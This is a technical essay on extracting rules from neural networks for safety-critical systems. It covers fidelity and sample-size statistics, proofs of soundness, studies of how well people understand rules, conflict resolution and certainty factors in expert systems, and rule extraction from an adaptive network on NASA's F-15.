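In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) trained a small network to judge whether cars were acceptable from their price and technical features, then fitted a decision tree to its answers with a simplified version of TREPAN. The network was 96.2% accurate and the tree 96.0%. With a fidelity of 95.1%, their accuracies could have differed by up to 4.9 points, but the disagreements almost cancelled out.

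When the network was wrong, the tree gave the same answer only 38.5% of the time. This figure is rough, since the percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 13 network errors, five of which the tree reproduced. Because there were only two possible answers, the tree was right whenever it disagreed with a wrong network. That is useful if the tree will replace the network, but an engineer who used the tree to find out how the network fails would have missed most of the failures.

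### When the disagreements are in the dangerous cases

Suppose that rules and a network agree in 980 of 1,000 cases, and that all 20 disagreements fall among the 40 hazardous cases. Fidelity is 98% overall but only 50% among the hazardous cases.

In general, if a share h of all cases is hazardous, the overall fidelity guarantees only that

fidelity in hazardous cases ≥ 1 − (1 − overall fidelity) / h

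If 4% of cases are hazardous and overall fidelity is 98%, fidelity on the hazardous cases could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Ensuring at least 99% on those cases through the overall figure alone would require an overall fidelity of at least 99.96%. If 2% of cases or fewer were hazardous, fidelity on them could be 0% even with an overall fidelity of 98%. It is much easier to collect hazardous cases separately and report the fidelity on them.

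Shortening a list of rules can cause this problem. Lal and Mithal's method, NN2Rules, produces rules that match the network on every possible input. On a dataset about nursery school admissions, it produced 280 rules. Removing the 38 that applied to no training case reduced overall fidelity only from 100% to 98.5%, but fidelity on the network's errors dropped to 53.1%. Lal and Mithal conclude that such lists can be pruned safely to make them easier to read. That may hold for their income data, where the pruned list still matched 98.2% of the network's errors. But the nursery result is a reason not to prune rules this way in a safety-related system, where a rule that no training case used may be the only description of what the network does in an accident.

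*Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks* (Odense, 2019) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between a network and its extracted rules, and the remedy depends on the cause. Compression error arises when continuous readings are converted into categories. For example, if the network switches an alarm on at 67 degrees but the rules can only express "above 60" and "above 70", the rules will be wrong for some temperatures between 60 and 70. Adding a threshold at 67 would fix this. Complexity error comes from a limit on the size of the rules. Raising the limit reduces the error but makes the rules harder to read. Structural error comes from the extraction algorithm or the format of its rules, so reducing it requires a different method.

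### How many test cases are enough

Engineers may find no disagreements at all and want to know how much that proves. Suppose the rules and the network disagree in a share p of all cases. If the test cases are independent, the probability that n of them contain no disagreement is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, an engineer needs enough cases to make this probability at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

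n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is roughly 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

| Disagreement rate to rule out | Cases needed for 95% confidence | Cases needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

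A single disagreement in 2,995 cases raises the 95% limit from 0.10% to about 0.16%. If the engineer then corrects the rules, the count has to start again with new cases, because the corrected rules were fitted to the old ones.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases that will arise in use. Plant records often violate both assumptions. A sensor that reports every second produces 86,400 readings a day, but if the vessel was in the same steady state all day, they are closer to one independent case than to 86,400. Records of normal operation also contain few accidents. To show that the disagreement rate is below 1 in 1,000 among hazardous cases, an engineer needs 2,995 hazardous cases, or about 75,000 independent records if 4% of them are hazardous. A simulator can generate hazardous cases directly, but the result then applies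 to accidents as the simulator represents them.

A rule and a network can agree on test cases that look representative and still rely on different inputs. Suppose that in all the records, coolant flow is low exactly when the vessel is above 70 degrees. A network that responds only to flow and a rule that mentions only temperature will agree in every test, but they will disagree when the flow meter fails. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* distinguishes external fidelity, which means making the same predictions, from internal fidelity, which means reaching them in the same way. All the formulas above measure only external fidelity. Odense notes that in some settings, such as legal cases, the reasoning matters as much as the conclusion, and considers decompositional methods better in this respect.

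### What soundness and completeness proofs add

A proof can replace sampling altogether. An extraction method is sound if every rule it produces is true of the network for every input the rule covers. It is complete if the rules together capture everything the network does. (This is a stronger requirement than the completeness defined above, which counts only whether some rule applies.)

SUBSET's four rules for unit A in the previous section are sound and complete. Without the fourth rule, IF B AND C AND D THEN A, the other three are still sound, but none covers the case in which B, C, D and E are all true. A program that treats A as off unless a rule applies will get that case wrong.

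If A is an alarm, sound rules never raise it when the network would not, but an incomplete set may fail to raise it when the network would. For a safety engineer, a missed alarm is more worrying than a false one. One solution is to extract sound rules for "alarm off" as well, and to treat any input that neither set covers as a reason to stop or call an operator.

Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001) proved in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* that their method is sound and complete for a restricted class of networks they call regular. The method reduces the search by partially ordering the possible inputs. Suppose that switching on any input can only push the network towards an alarm. If the alarm is on for "above 60" and "rising", it must also be on when "low flow" is true as well, so the program does not need to query that case. If the alarm is off for some combination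 of inputs, it must also be off when only some of those inputs are on.

Most trained networks are not regular. For these, Garcez and colleagues find regular subnetworks, extract rules from each and combine the rules. This keeps the result sound but loses completeness, as they acknowledge in an earlier technical report (1998). The rules still had very high fidelity in their experiments. But the search remains combinatorial, and the survey *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019) concludes that such approaches do not scale to networks of current size.

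NN2Rules achieves both properties for small networks of ReLU units with categorical inputs. Within certain regions of the input space, each unit's output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The algorithm finds these regions for the first layer, combines them for the next layer, and continues until it has a list of regions in which the network's answer is yes. Lal and Mithal used networks with only nine hidden units, but the exact list for predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year still had 12,802 rules. The training data contained only 1,793 different combinations of inputs with a positive answer, so a list of those combinations would have been about a seventh as long. Part of the excess arises because the algorithm always considers the inputs in the same order, which splits some rules into many pieces.

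Neither property makes the rules accurate. If a network has learned to ignore a stuck sensor, a sound rule will reproduce that mistake. Proving one rule also does not show that the whole set is free of contradictions and gaps. Wurm shows that, for ReLU networks, checking for either is at least as hard as checking whether a single rule holds.

### Whether people understand short rules

Rules and conditions are easy to count, but what matters is whether someone can use them. Schaaf and colleagues give the example of a tree that judges a mushroom only by whether it has an odour, which is too short to teach a reader almost anything about how the network works. They preferred a tree with an average path length of 6.1, which shows how several features combine, but this was their own impression and they recommended a user study to check it. *A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network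 Ensembles* reports that Freitas also doubts that fewer rules are necessarily easier to understand, and proposes counting the conditions behind each prediction instead.

Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, gave about 50 students the same kind of model in several formats and asked them to classify cases and answer questions about it. The students answered more accurately, faster and more confidently with decision tables than with trees or if-then rules. Larger models were harder to use in every format. Layout therefore mattered as well as size, but none of the usual formulas accounts for layout.

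In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of rule sets in a more controlled way. People had to work out what the rules would recommend, check a recommendation, or say whether changing one fact would alter it. New intermediate concepts slowed them down more than repeated conditions did. This is a drawback for systems like KBANN, whose rules rely on intermediate concepts such as "overheating". However, the effect may be smaller in practice, because the experiment used invented concepts and a plant engineer already knows what overheating means.

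People may also find a longer rule more convincing. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-Based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2020) showed crowd workers pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible. Across about 3,000 judgments, the workers had no strong preference for short rules, and in some subject areas they weakly preferred long ones. People can find a rule plausible without understanding it, and an extra condition can make a rule sound better informed even if the rule is no more accurate.

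The most troubling result for safety comes from a study of linear models rather than rules. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 3,800 people, most of whom estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features, and some people saw its internal workings while others saw only its predictions. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model predicted its output better, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing when it made a large mistake. The researchers suggest that the extra information overloaded them.

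None of these participants were engineers with several weeks to review a system and the authority to reject it, and such reviewers might do better. But the studies give a reason to test comprehension directly, for example by planting a known error in the rules and counting how many reviewers find it.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

The discussion so far assumes that a network is trained first and explained afterwards. Rudin (2019), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects this approach. An explanation that always agreed with the black box would be equivalent to it, so the black box would be unnecessary. If the explanation agrees only some of the time, it is wrong in the remaining cases, and a person affected by a decision cannot tell whether theirs is one of them. An explanation with 90% fidelity is therefore not reliable enough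 for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin also argues that readable models usually lose little accuracy, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or temperature. Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. CORELS, an algorithm that finds a provably optimal list of rules for a chosen penalty on complexity, produced three short rules based on age, sex and previous offences. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool that some US courts use.

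Odense recounts a case that Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015, in which a model for predicting hospital patients' survival had learned to treat a particularly deadly combination of symptoms as low risk. Patients with those symptoms had survived more often because doctors rushed them into emergency care. Using the model to decide whom to send home could have killed such patients. People found the problem by inspecting what the model had learned. Test accuracy would not have revealed it, since the test records contained the same pattern.

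London (2019) takes the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, arguing that careful evidence of accuracy can matter more than an explanation. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The argument is persuasive where a trial can test the system under the conditions of use. In the hospital case, such a trial would have meant sending some of those patients home. The argument also offers limited help to a plant, where the accidents that matter may never have happened.

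Exact extraction challenges the first step of Rudin's argument because it shows that an explanation does not have to be an approximation. In practice the challenge is weak. Nobody can review 12,802 rules, and if an exact list is short enough to read, an engineer can run it and discard the network, as Rudin would advise. The network can still be useful as a teacher. Lal and Mithal trained one tree directly on the data and another on the network's answers. On the car data, the directly trained tree was 93.4% accurate and the network-trained tree was 96.0% accurate. On the contraception survey, the accuracies were 61.0% and 65.1%, and on the other two datasets they were almost equal.

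In the same experiments, the directly trained trees were between 1.1 and 3.7 percentage points less accurate than the networks. In Craven's tests, which used problems picked to favour networks, the gap reached ten points. Whether a gap of a few points matters depends on the kind of error. A plant might accept more false alarms, but not more missed alarms, in exchange for rules that its engineers can check.

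Rudin's claim is hardest to apply to images and other raw signals, since a rule about a single pixel means nothing to a reader. Odense searched for M-of-N rules in several deep networks and found that, in general, only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate. Readers could see how such a network combines its last set of features, but not how it computes them. For these inputs, the realistic alternative to a black box may be a modular system that applies readable rules to the network's outputs, though those rules may then act on mislabelled symbols.

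Researchers are still developing networks that are readable by design. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* cites Rudin's argument and adds that an approximate explanation can be systematically wrong without anyone noticing. One of its tests was MONK-3, which is related to the problem with 432 imaginary figures that Towell and Shavlik used. The trained network corresponded exactly to a short formula. Under this formula, a figure belongs to the class unless it has a certain body shape or jacket colour. The formula was 97.2% accurate, and the paper describes it as the true rule.

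The true MONK-3 rule also includes any figure that wears a green jacket and holds a sword, even if its body has the excluded shape. There are 12 such exceptions among the 432 figures, and they account for the entire 2.8% that the formula gets wrong. The formula has perfect fidelity and almost perfect accuracy, and anyone can read it in a few seconds, but it omits this exception completely. Only readers who already knew about the exception would notice that it was missing.

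## Running extracted rules in an expert system

An expert who notices the exception missing from the MONK-3 formula can add it as a second rule: IF the jacket is green AND the figure holds a sword THEN it belongs to the class. The new rule and the old formula then give opposite answers for 12 figures, so the inference engine has to select one.

A rule fires when its conditions hold and the engine applies it. Sometimes no rule fires. If the conditions of several rules hold and their conclusions differ, the engine needs a procedure for choosing between them, called conflict resolution. Extracted rules often need conflict resolution because an extraction algorithm may produce each rule separately, whereas a person who writes a rule base usually thinks about how the rules fit together.

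### Which rule goes first

The simplest procedure is to put the rules in a fixed order and stop at the first one that matches. Suppose an algorithm has extracted two rules from a network trained on plant records:

A. IF the temperature is above 60 THEN the alarm is on.

B. IF the temperature is above 60 AND a cleaning cycle is running THEN the alarm is off.

The records contain 50 cases above 60 degrees. In 45 of them the vessel was overheating, and in the other 5 hot cleaning water had warmed it harmlessly. Rule A matches all 50 cases and is correct in 45. Rule B matches only the 5 cleaning cases and is correct in all of them. The engine raises 5 false alarms if it tries A first, because it never reaches B, and makes no errors if it tries B first.

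It is easy to overlook that a rule base depends on its order. Kamruzzaman and Islam (2010), in *Extraction of Symbolic Rules from Artificial Neural Networks*, describe an algorithm whose rules are supposed to work in any order. For a dataset of 150 iris flowers, it produced two rules and a default:

1. IF the petal length is at most 1.9 cm THEN the flower is a setosa.
2. IF the petal length is at most 4.9 cm AND the petal width is at most 1.6 cm THEN it is a versicolor.
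3. Otherwise it is a virginica.

In this order, the rules make three errors. But all 50 setosas also satisfy rule 2, because their petals are short and narrow. An engine that tried rule 2 first would classify them all as versicolors, and accuracy would drop from 98% to about 65%. Adding "petal length above 1.9 cm" to rule 2 would prevent this.

*A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* explains that every rule after the first in an ordered list contains an implicit "else". Someone reading rule 40 has to remember that the first 39 did not apply. People can read the rules in an unordered set one at a time, but several may fire together.

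### Taha and Ghosh's three measures

Taha and Ghosh (1999), in *Symbolic interpretation of artificial neural networks*, developed three techniques for extracting rules and a method for ordering them. They tested the techniques on the iris and breast cancer datasets, which many later researchers also used.

*Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (Kamruzzaman and Hasan, 2005) summarises rule-extraction techniques, including BIO-RE, which works on any kind of network but requires inputs that are either on or off. *Symbolic interpretation of artificial neural networks using genetic algorithms* (Yedjour, Benyettou and Yedjour, 2018) converts inputs with a formula from Taha and Ghosh, which sets an input to 1 if its value is at least the average. This is crude for a plant, because if the average temperature is 45 degrees, the rules can test whether the temperature has reached 45 but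 not whether it has reached 60 or 70.

Partial-RE examines the weights instead. Starting from the largest positive weight, it searches for single inputs that can switch a unit on regardless of the other inputs, and turns each one into a rule. Full-RE searches for all the rules in the weights and accepts inputs with any range of values.

The ordering method gives each rule three scores. Soundness is the number of cases in which the rule fires and gives the right answer. Completeness is the number of cases it gets right that no earlier rule has already classified. The false-alarm measure is the number of cases in which it fires and gives the wrong answer. (Soundness and completeness here are counts for single rules, unlike the properties of whole rule sets in the previous section.) For the two plant rules, in an engine that stops at the first match, the scores are:

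| Order | Rule | Soundness | Completeness | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| A, then B | B | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B, then A | B | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| B, then A | A | 45 | 45 | 0 |

An engineer who sorted by soundness alone would put A first and get the five errors. The other two columns show that this is a mistake, since A has false alarms and B contributes nothing.

Other researchers use different criteria. Lal and Mithal start with the rules that match the most training cases. This would put A first, but the order cannot change the answer in their system because every rule has the same conclusion. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors* (2019) looks for the rule that best predicts when a detector will succeed or fail. It chooses the rule with the highest precision (the share of its matches that are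 correct) on separate test data, breaking ties by preferring the rule that matches more cases and then the one with fewer features. This would put B first, because its precision is 100% and A's is 90%.

However, five correct cases are weak evidence, since a rule that is right only 55% of the time would get five out of five about once in 20 attempts. Putting B first still reduces errors if B is right in more than half of all cleaning cycles, because A is wrong whenever B is right. A's 90% accuracy over all 50 cases is irrelevant to this choice. If a missed alarm is much worse than a false one, B must be right in much more than half of those cycles.

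Rules that cover few cases can also reflect chance patterns in the data. Duch (2010), in *Logical rules extracted from data*, reports that a decision-tree program classified 91.5% of 106 appendicitis patients correctly with three rules. The program could reach 97.2% with seven rules, but Duch rejects these as overfitting because each covers only one or two patients. In a plant, such a rule may describe the only two near-accidents on record, so an engineer should examine the cases it covers before deleting it.

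Automatic filters remove rules without that check. Yedjour and colleagues remove every rule with support below 10%, though they warn that a high threshold can remove interesting rules. Support is the share of all cases that satisfy both a rule's conditions and its conclusion, so if 4% of a plant's records were hazardous, this filter would delete every rule that detects a hazard.

### When no rule fires

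A default rule supplies an answer when no other rule fires. Kamruzzaman and Islam extracted one rule, which classifies a breast tumour as benign if three measurements are low. Their default is "malignant", so a tumour that does not meet the rule leads to more investigation rather than a missed cancer. The rule and its default classified 96.3% of the test cases correctly.

The most common answer can be a poor default for cases that no rule covers. The default in Duch's thyroid rules is "normal", which is true of about 93% of the patients. A similar default in a plant would make the accuracy look good, but it would classify a previously unseen fault as normal. The right default depends on how harmful each kind of error is. One heart disease benchmark, for example, counts a missed case as five times as bad as a false alarm.

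Deleting rules makes the system rely more on its default answer. Lal and Mithal's lists contain only rules for "yes", so the default is "no". When they dropped the rules that matched no training case, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.2% on the car data and rose from 64.7% to 65.4% on the contraception survey.

A default can also be wrong. Duch lists several sets of rules for 699 breast tumours under the heading "malignant", with "benign" as the default. These labels must be swapped, because one of the "malignant" rules has two errors and an accuracy of 99.5%, so it covers about 400 tumours, but only 241 tumours in the data were malignant. An engine that ran these rules as printed would classify most of the cancers as benign.

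If the engine has separate rules for each answer, it can hand cases it cannot classify to a person instead of guessing. Duch gives such rules for the iris flowers. They classify 139 flowers without error and leave 11 unclassified. Another set classifies nearly all the flowers with 98% accuracy, or about three mistakes. A botanist would therefore have to examine 11 flowers to prevent about three mistakes, and a doctor would have to examine 51 of the tumour cases to prevent seven.

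Duch counted the errors on the same cases he had used to fit these rules, so the rules would probably make some mistakes on new cases. Better evidence comes from a test on NASA Space Shuttle data, in which a set of 17 rules made no errors on 14,500 new cases and left only nine unclassified.

The operator receives the hardest cases, with no suggested answer, and a vessel may keep heating up while the operator thinks. The engine therefore needs a safe temporary action, such as keeping the alarm on until somebody responds.

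### Conflicts with hand-written rules

Suppose the engineer's rule turns the alarm on at 65 degrees and rising, but an extracted rule turns it off in the same situation if the coolant flow is normal. The engineer may have been too cautious, or the records may not include the kind of accident the engineer had in mind. A score based on those records cannot show which explanation is right.

A cautious design lets extracted rules raise an alarm but never cancel one raised by a hand-written safety limit. The engine records each contradiction, and an expert later decides whether to change the limit. This design will produce some unnecessary alarms. Where a wrong answer does little harm, as when the system ranks possible causes for a repair team, the rule with the better record can take priority.

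The engine should resolve a contradiction before it draws further conclusions. If it adds "overheating" to the working memory, starts the standby pump, and only then applies a rule that rejects overheating, it has to withdraw everything it inferred from "overheating", and it cannot undo the effect of the cold water on the hot vessel.

### Certainty factors

MYCIN could combine its rules instead of always having to choose between them. Each rule had a certainty factor, a number expressing how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. Certainty factors ranged from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), with 0 meaning no evidence either way. MYCIN calculated the certainty of a rule's conclusion by multiplying the rule's factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. For example, if a rule has a factor of 0.8 and its conditions have certainties of 0.9 and 0.75, the conclusion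 has a certainty of 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

If two rules support the same conclusion with factors a and b, the combined certainty is

a + b(1 − a)

The second rule closes a fraction b of the gap that the first left. With 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. For any number of supporting rules, Lacher (2007), in *Processes for Automated and Machine Assisted Knowledge Discovery*, gives the equivalent formula

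1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) … (1 − xₙ)

Evidence against the conclusion accumulates in the same way. EMYCIN, a general-purpose version of MYCIN without the medical knowledge, then subtracts the total against from the total for, and divides the result by 1 minus the smaller total. For example, totals of 0.8 for and 0.5 against give (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

These formulas treat every rule as separate evidence, which is often false of extracted rules. Suppose one rule concludes "overheating" above 60 degrees with a factor of 0.5, and another concludes it above 70 degrees with a factor of 0.6. At 72 degrees both fire, and the engine calculates a certainty of 0.8. But any temperature above 70 is also above 60, so the first rule adds no evidence and the certainty should stay at 0.6. Both rules also rely on the same thermometer, so if it sticks, both will be wrong.

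The error grows with the number of overlapping rules, and extraction algorithms can produce hundreds. Five rules with a certainty factor of 0.5 that all depend on one reading give a combined certainty of 0.97. One remedy is to group the rules that share evidence and use only the highest factor in each group.

The factors also need checking. According to Kamruzzaman and Hasan, Partial-RE sets a rule's factor to the output of the unit the rule comes from. With the smooth activation function described earlier, a unit with a total of 2 outputs 0.88. This number measures how strongly the network responds, but the rule may be right much less than 88% of the time.

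### Expert networks

Lacher's expert networks learn certainty factors from data, which spares experts the tedious job of choosing them. The method first translates the rule base into a network, as KBANN does, with a unit for each statement and each AND or NOT. The weights into a statement's unit are the certainty factors of the rules that conclude it, and the unit combines them with the MYCIN formulas instead of a weighted sum. Before training, the network gives the same answers as the expert system.

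Backpropagation adjusts only the certainty factors, while the weights leading into the logical units stay at 1. Because every trained weight is still the certainty factor of a particular rule, the expert system can use the trained weights directly, without rule extraction.

Training can also correct double counting. In the thermometer example, it could lower the factor of the "above 70" rule from 0.6 to 0.2. The engine would then calculate the right certainty, 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, but an engineer who read that rule by itself might think a temperature above 70 was weak evidence of overheating. The trained factor measures how much a rule adds to the others, which is harder to judge from experience than the strength of the rule by itself.

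### Neurules

Neurules put a small neural unit inside each rule. Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas (2001), in *An Efficient Hybrid Rule Based Inference Engine with Explanation Capability*, give every condition a weight and every rule a bias. A true condition counts as 1, a false one as −1 and an unknown one as 0, and the rule fires if the weighted total is positive. One of their examples uses an imaginary drug and two imaginary diseases borrowed from Gallant. Its bias is −2.2, and the other weights are in brackets:

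IF the patient is allergic to placibin (−5.4), has supercilliosis (4.6), has namastosis (1.8) THEN prescribe placibin.

For a patient with supercilliosis and no allergy, the total is −2.2 + 5.4 + 4.6 = 7.8. Namastosis can change this by at most 1.8, so the engine does not need its value. In general, the engine divides the size of the known total by the largest amount the unknown conditions could contribute. If this ratio, called the firing potential, is above 1, the result is certain. When no rule is certain, the engine picks the one with the highest potential and looks for its next missing condition.

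A failed rule does not prove its conclusion false. In the example, two neurules recommend a drug called posiboost. When the first fails, the engine does not reject the drug until it has evaluated the second, which fires.

Hatzilygeroudis and Prentzas compared their engine with two purely connectionist ones, including Gallant's MACIE. The neurule engine needed 202 questions for 56 cases of the imaginary diseases, while MACIE needed 231. For 24 cases of fitting contact lenses, the neurule engine needed 79 and MACIE 101. The neurule engine did less computation than MACIE on the first problem, examining 586 conditions against 986, but more on the second, examining 602 against 443. Both problems are tiny, so each result is weak evidence of how the engines would compare on an industrial rule base.

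### Explaining an answer

An engine can explain an answer by listing the rules that fired and the facts that matched them, as MYCIN did when a physician typed HOW. For an ordered rule list, the explanation also needs to include the earlier rules that failed to match, because their failure is part of the reason for the answer. If the answer came from the default, the explanation should show that no other rule matched. If several rules contributed to a certainty factor, the operator also needs to know which sensors those rules share.

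A neurule engine turns its weighted rules into ordinary if-then rules. It keeps the conditions that favoured the conclusion and drops those that were unnecessary. For one imaginary patient, the explanation was: IF the patient has hair loss AND does not have red ears THEN the disease is supercilliosis. This rule is valid because the diagnosis follows whether or not the patient has swollen feet. But the absence of swollen feet counted against the diagnosis, reducing the total from 4.0 to 0.4. The explanation omits this, so a doctor would not know how close the decision was.

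Another explanation in the same example is dangerously wrong. As printed, it recommends placibin if the patient has supercilliosis and is allergic to placibin. The patient had no allergy, and the weights prevent the rule from firing for anyone who does. This is probably a misprint, since the method should have produced "is not allergic". The engine's decision was correct, but a doctor who trusted the explanation could have harmed the next patient.

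Recent systems use language models to write explanations, which adds another possible source of these errors. *Semantic AI for Future Industries* describes a pipeline in which a logical reasoner applies the rules and ChatGPT explains the results in ordinary language. ChatGPT also gives the network's internal features readable names and translates rules into a query language so they can be run another way. An operator can catch a misleading explanation if the screen shows the original rule beside it. A wrong name is harder to catch because it appears in the rule itself, and a mistranslated rule can change the answer.

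### Maintaining the rules after retraining

Engineers who retrain the network on new records must also extract the rules again. The new rules may differ considerably from the old ones even if the network performs equally well, just as Schaaf and colleagues' ten trees differed from each other. Comparing the two sets line by line is therefore of little use. It is more informative to run both on the same cases and give an expert those where the answer changed, starting with the hazardous ones.

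The engineers also have to recalculate the rule order and the certainty factors, because adding one rule near the top of a list can change the completeness and false-alarm scores of every rule below it.

Extracting rules again can erase corrections that experts have made by hand. Suppose an engineer raised a limit in the extracted rules from 70 to 75 degrees after replacing the vessel's lining. If most of the training records predate the new lining, the next extraction will probably restore the old limit. Engineers can prevent this by storing their corrections as separate rules with a higher priority and recording the reason for each, so that they can later review whether it is still needed. They can also use KBANN to insert the corrected rule into the network before training, but training may change it again.

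Barr pointed out in 1999, writing about validating rule bases, that test results apply only to the parts of the rule base that the tests reach. A high score on the old test cases therefore does not show that the whole new rule base works. If a base of 300 rules passes every test but only 120 rules fire, the other 180 remain untested. Engineers should count how often each rule fires during testing and write test cases for those that never do.

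Training can also help find faulty rules. *Truth Maintenance Under Uncertainty* describes experiments in which researchers converted a rule base for diagnosing jaundice into a network with 20 inputs, three middle units and five outputs. They added a few connections that contradicted medical knowledge, then used training examples to identify and correct the errors. The paper compares this approach with TEIRESIAS, an earlier program that helped experts trace a wrong answer from MYCIN to the rule responsible. In theory, the network method could handle about 10,000 rules, more than an expert could easily review. But it cannot fix mistakes in the overall reasoning strategy or rules that need a different kind of condition, so experts still have to correct those.

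## Using extracted rules to argue that a neural network is safe

When a neural network still controls a machine, extracting rules from it does not change how the machine behaves. The rules can only serve as evidence about the network. They can expose a fault, or they can help to show that a certain kind of fault is absent, which is much harder. Researchers explored both uses in the early 2000s, on a fighter aircraft and a jet engine.

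### The adaptive network on NASA's F-15

Flight-control software needs values for an aircraft's stability and control derivatives, which describe how it will respond, for example how strongly the nose tends to pitch when the angle of attack changes. These values vary with speed and altitude, and can change suddenly if an actuator fails. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control project estimated them with two kinds of neural network. Engineers trained the first kind on the ground and then froze it. The second, a dynamic cell structure network, kept learning in flight to allow for failures. By 2004 the system had completed flight tests on a heavily modified F-15 that could simulate actuator failures.

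In *Rule Extraction From Dynamic Cell Structure Neural Networks* (2004), Darrah, Taylor and Skias asked whether extracted rules could help engineers check this second network. Engineers usually check a network by testing it on data similar to its training data, but this reveals little about a network that will change after the test.

Each neuron in a dynamic cell structure stores one point in the space of possible inputs. When an input arrives, the network finds the neuron whose point is closest. All the inputs closest to the same neuron make up its cell. Learning moves the closest point a little towards the new input:

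new point = old point + ε × (input − old point)

The constant ε sets the step size. Neighbouring points also move, with their own step size, and the network can add neurons as it learns.

The extraction algorithm produces one rule per cell:

1. Train the network, recording which neuron was closest to each training input.
2. Collect the inputs that share a neuron.
3. Find the smallest and largest value of each input variable in that group.
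4. Join these ranges with AND to form the IF part. The THEN part is the neuron's category or, if the outputs are numbers, a range for each output.

The conditions of each rule therefore describe a box. For example, one rule for the iris data classified a flower as virginica if its sepals were 5.6 to 7.9 cm long and 2.2 to 3.8 cm wide, and its petals were 4.8 to 6.9 cm long and 1.4 to 2.5 cm wide.

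Darrah and colleagues rotated the test set as Towell and Shavlik had, but with five groups instead of ten. The rules and the network agreed on 123 of the 150 flowers (82%). Irises are easy to classify, so 27 disagreements is a lot.

### Why boxes fit the cells badly

The boundary between two cells runs halfway between their points, usually at a slant, while the sides of a box are always parallel to the axes. Suppose a network has two inputs, x and y, and two neurons, A at (0, 0) and B at (2, 2). The boundary is the line x + y = 2. If the training inputs in A's cell are (0, 0), (1.8, 0) and (0, 1.8), A's box runs from 0 to 1.8 in both directions. If those in B's cell are (2, 2), (0.5, 2) and (2, 0.5), B's box runs from 0.5 to 2 in both directions.

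The input (1.5, 1.5) lies in both boxes, so both rules fire, although the network clearly assigns it to B. The input (0.2, 1.9) also belongs to B, but it lies in neither box, so no rule fires. Overlaps and gaps like these could account for many of the 27 disagreements, though Darrah and colleagues do not break the figure down.

The boxes also end where the training data end, but the outermost cells have no outer limit. This network would assign (100, 100) to B, just as it would (2, 2), and an engineer could not learn this from the rules.

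Darrah and colleagues call their algorithm a simplistic attempt to capture the cells. They considered describing the cells' true shapes, but for a network with many inputs, those descriptions might be no easier to understand than the network's weights.

### The flight-simulator rules

The flight data came from an F-15 simulator at West Virginia University, and had seven inputs and 26 outputs. Five networks shared the work, one for each aerodynamic coefficient. These are three of the rules from the network for pitching moment, with the numbers rounded:

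| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF Mach number | 0.739 to 0.774 | 0.774 to 0.789 | 0.785 to 0.818 |
| AND altitude (presumably in feet) | 20,271 to 21,234 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 19,206 to 19,999 |
| AND angle of attack | 2.151 to 2.462 | 1.832 to 2.141 | 1.255 to 1.831 |
| AND sideslip angle | −0.079 to 0.004 | −0.022 to 0.021 | −0.208 to 0.649 |
| THEN cma | 0.346 to 0.409 | 0.406 to 0.478 | 0.274 to 0.405 |
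| AND cmdc | −0.003 to 0.003 | 0.003 to 0.008 | 0.008 to 0.017 |
| AND cmds and cmq | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rules also have gaps between them. At Mach 0.787, an altitude of 19,900 and no sideslip, the aircraft meets the second and third rules' conditions on those three inputs. But the rules' unrounded limits for angle of attack are 1.8311 and 1.8323, so neither rule covers an angle of 1.8317. The network still gives an answer in this tiny gap, but none of the three rules does.

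The 82% agreement comes from rules that sort iris flowers into three categories, not from the flight rules. With categories, two answers either match or differ. A flight rule gives a range, and a wide enough range would rarely be wrong. Darrah and colleagues had not yet chosen a way to measure the flight rules' accuracy, but they planned to examine how much of the input space the rules cover and how far the boxes depart from the cells. Until someone does this, nobody knows whether the flight rules match their network better or worse than the iris rules matched theirs.

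### Comparing the rules with the requirements

The project's requirements document gave an acceptable range for each input, and an engineer can compare these ranges with the IF parts of the rules. The acceptable ranges for Mach number and altitude, for example, exclude zero, so a rule whose range for either input includes zero is worth checking. Darrah and colleagues suggest that such a rule could arise if the first two neurons started at zero, which might distort the cells and let in values from outside the flight envelope.

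The published algorithm would not reliably catch that fault. It sets the sides of each box from the training inputs, so badly placed neurons could distort the cells while every box stayed within the range of the data. A rule that exceeds the limits shows that inputs beyond them reached the network during training. This is useful to know, especially after a simulated failure, which may push learning beyond the expected ranges. But even if every rule stays within the limits, the rules don't show how the network behaves outside them.

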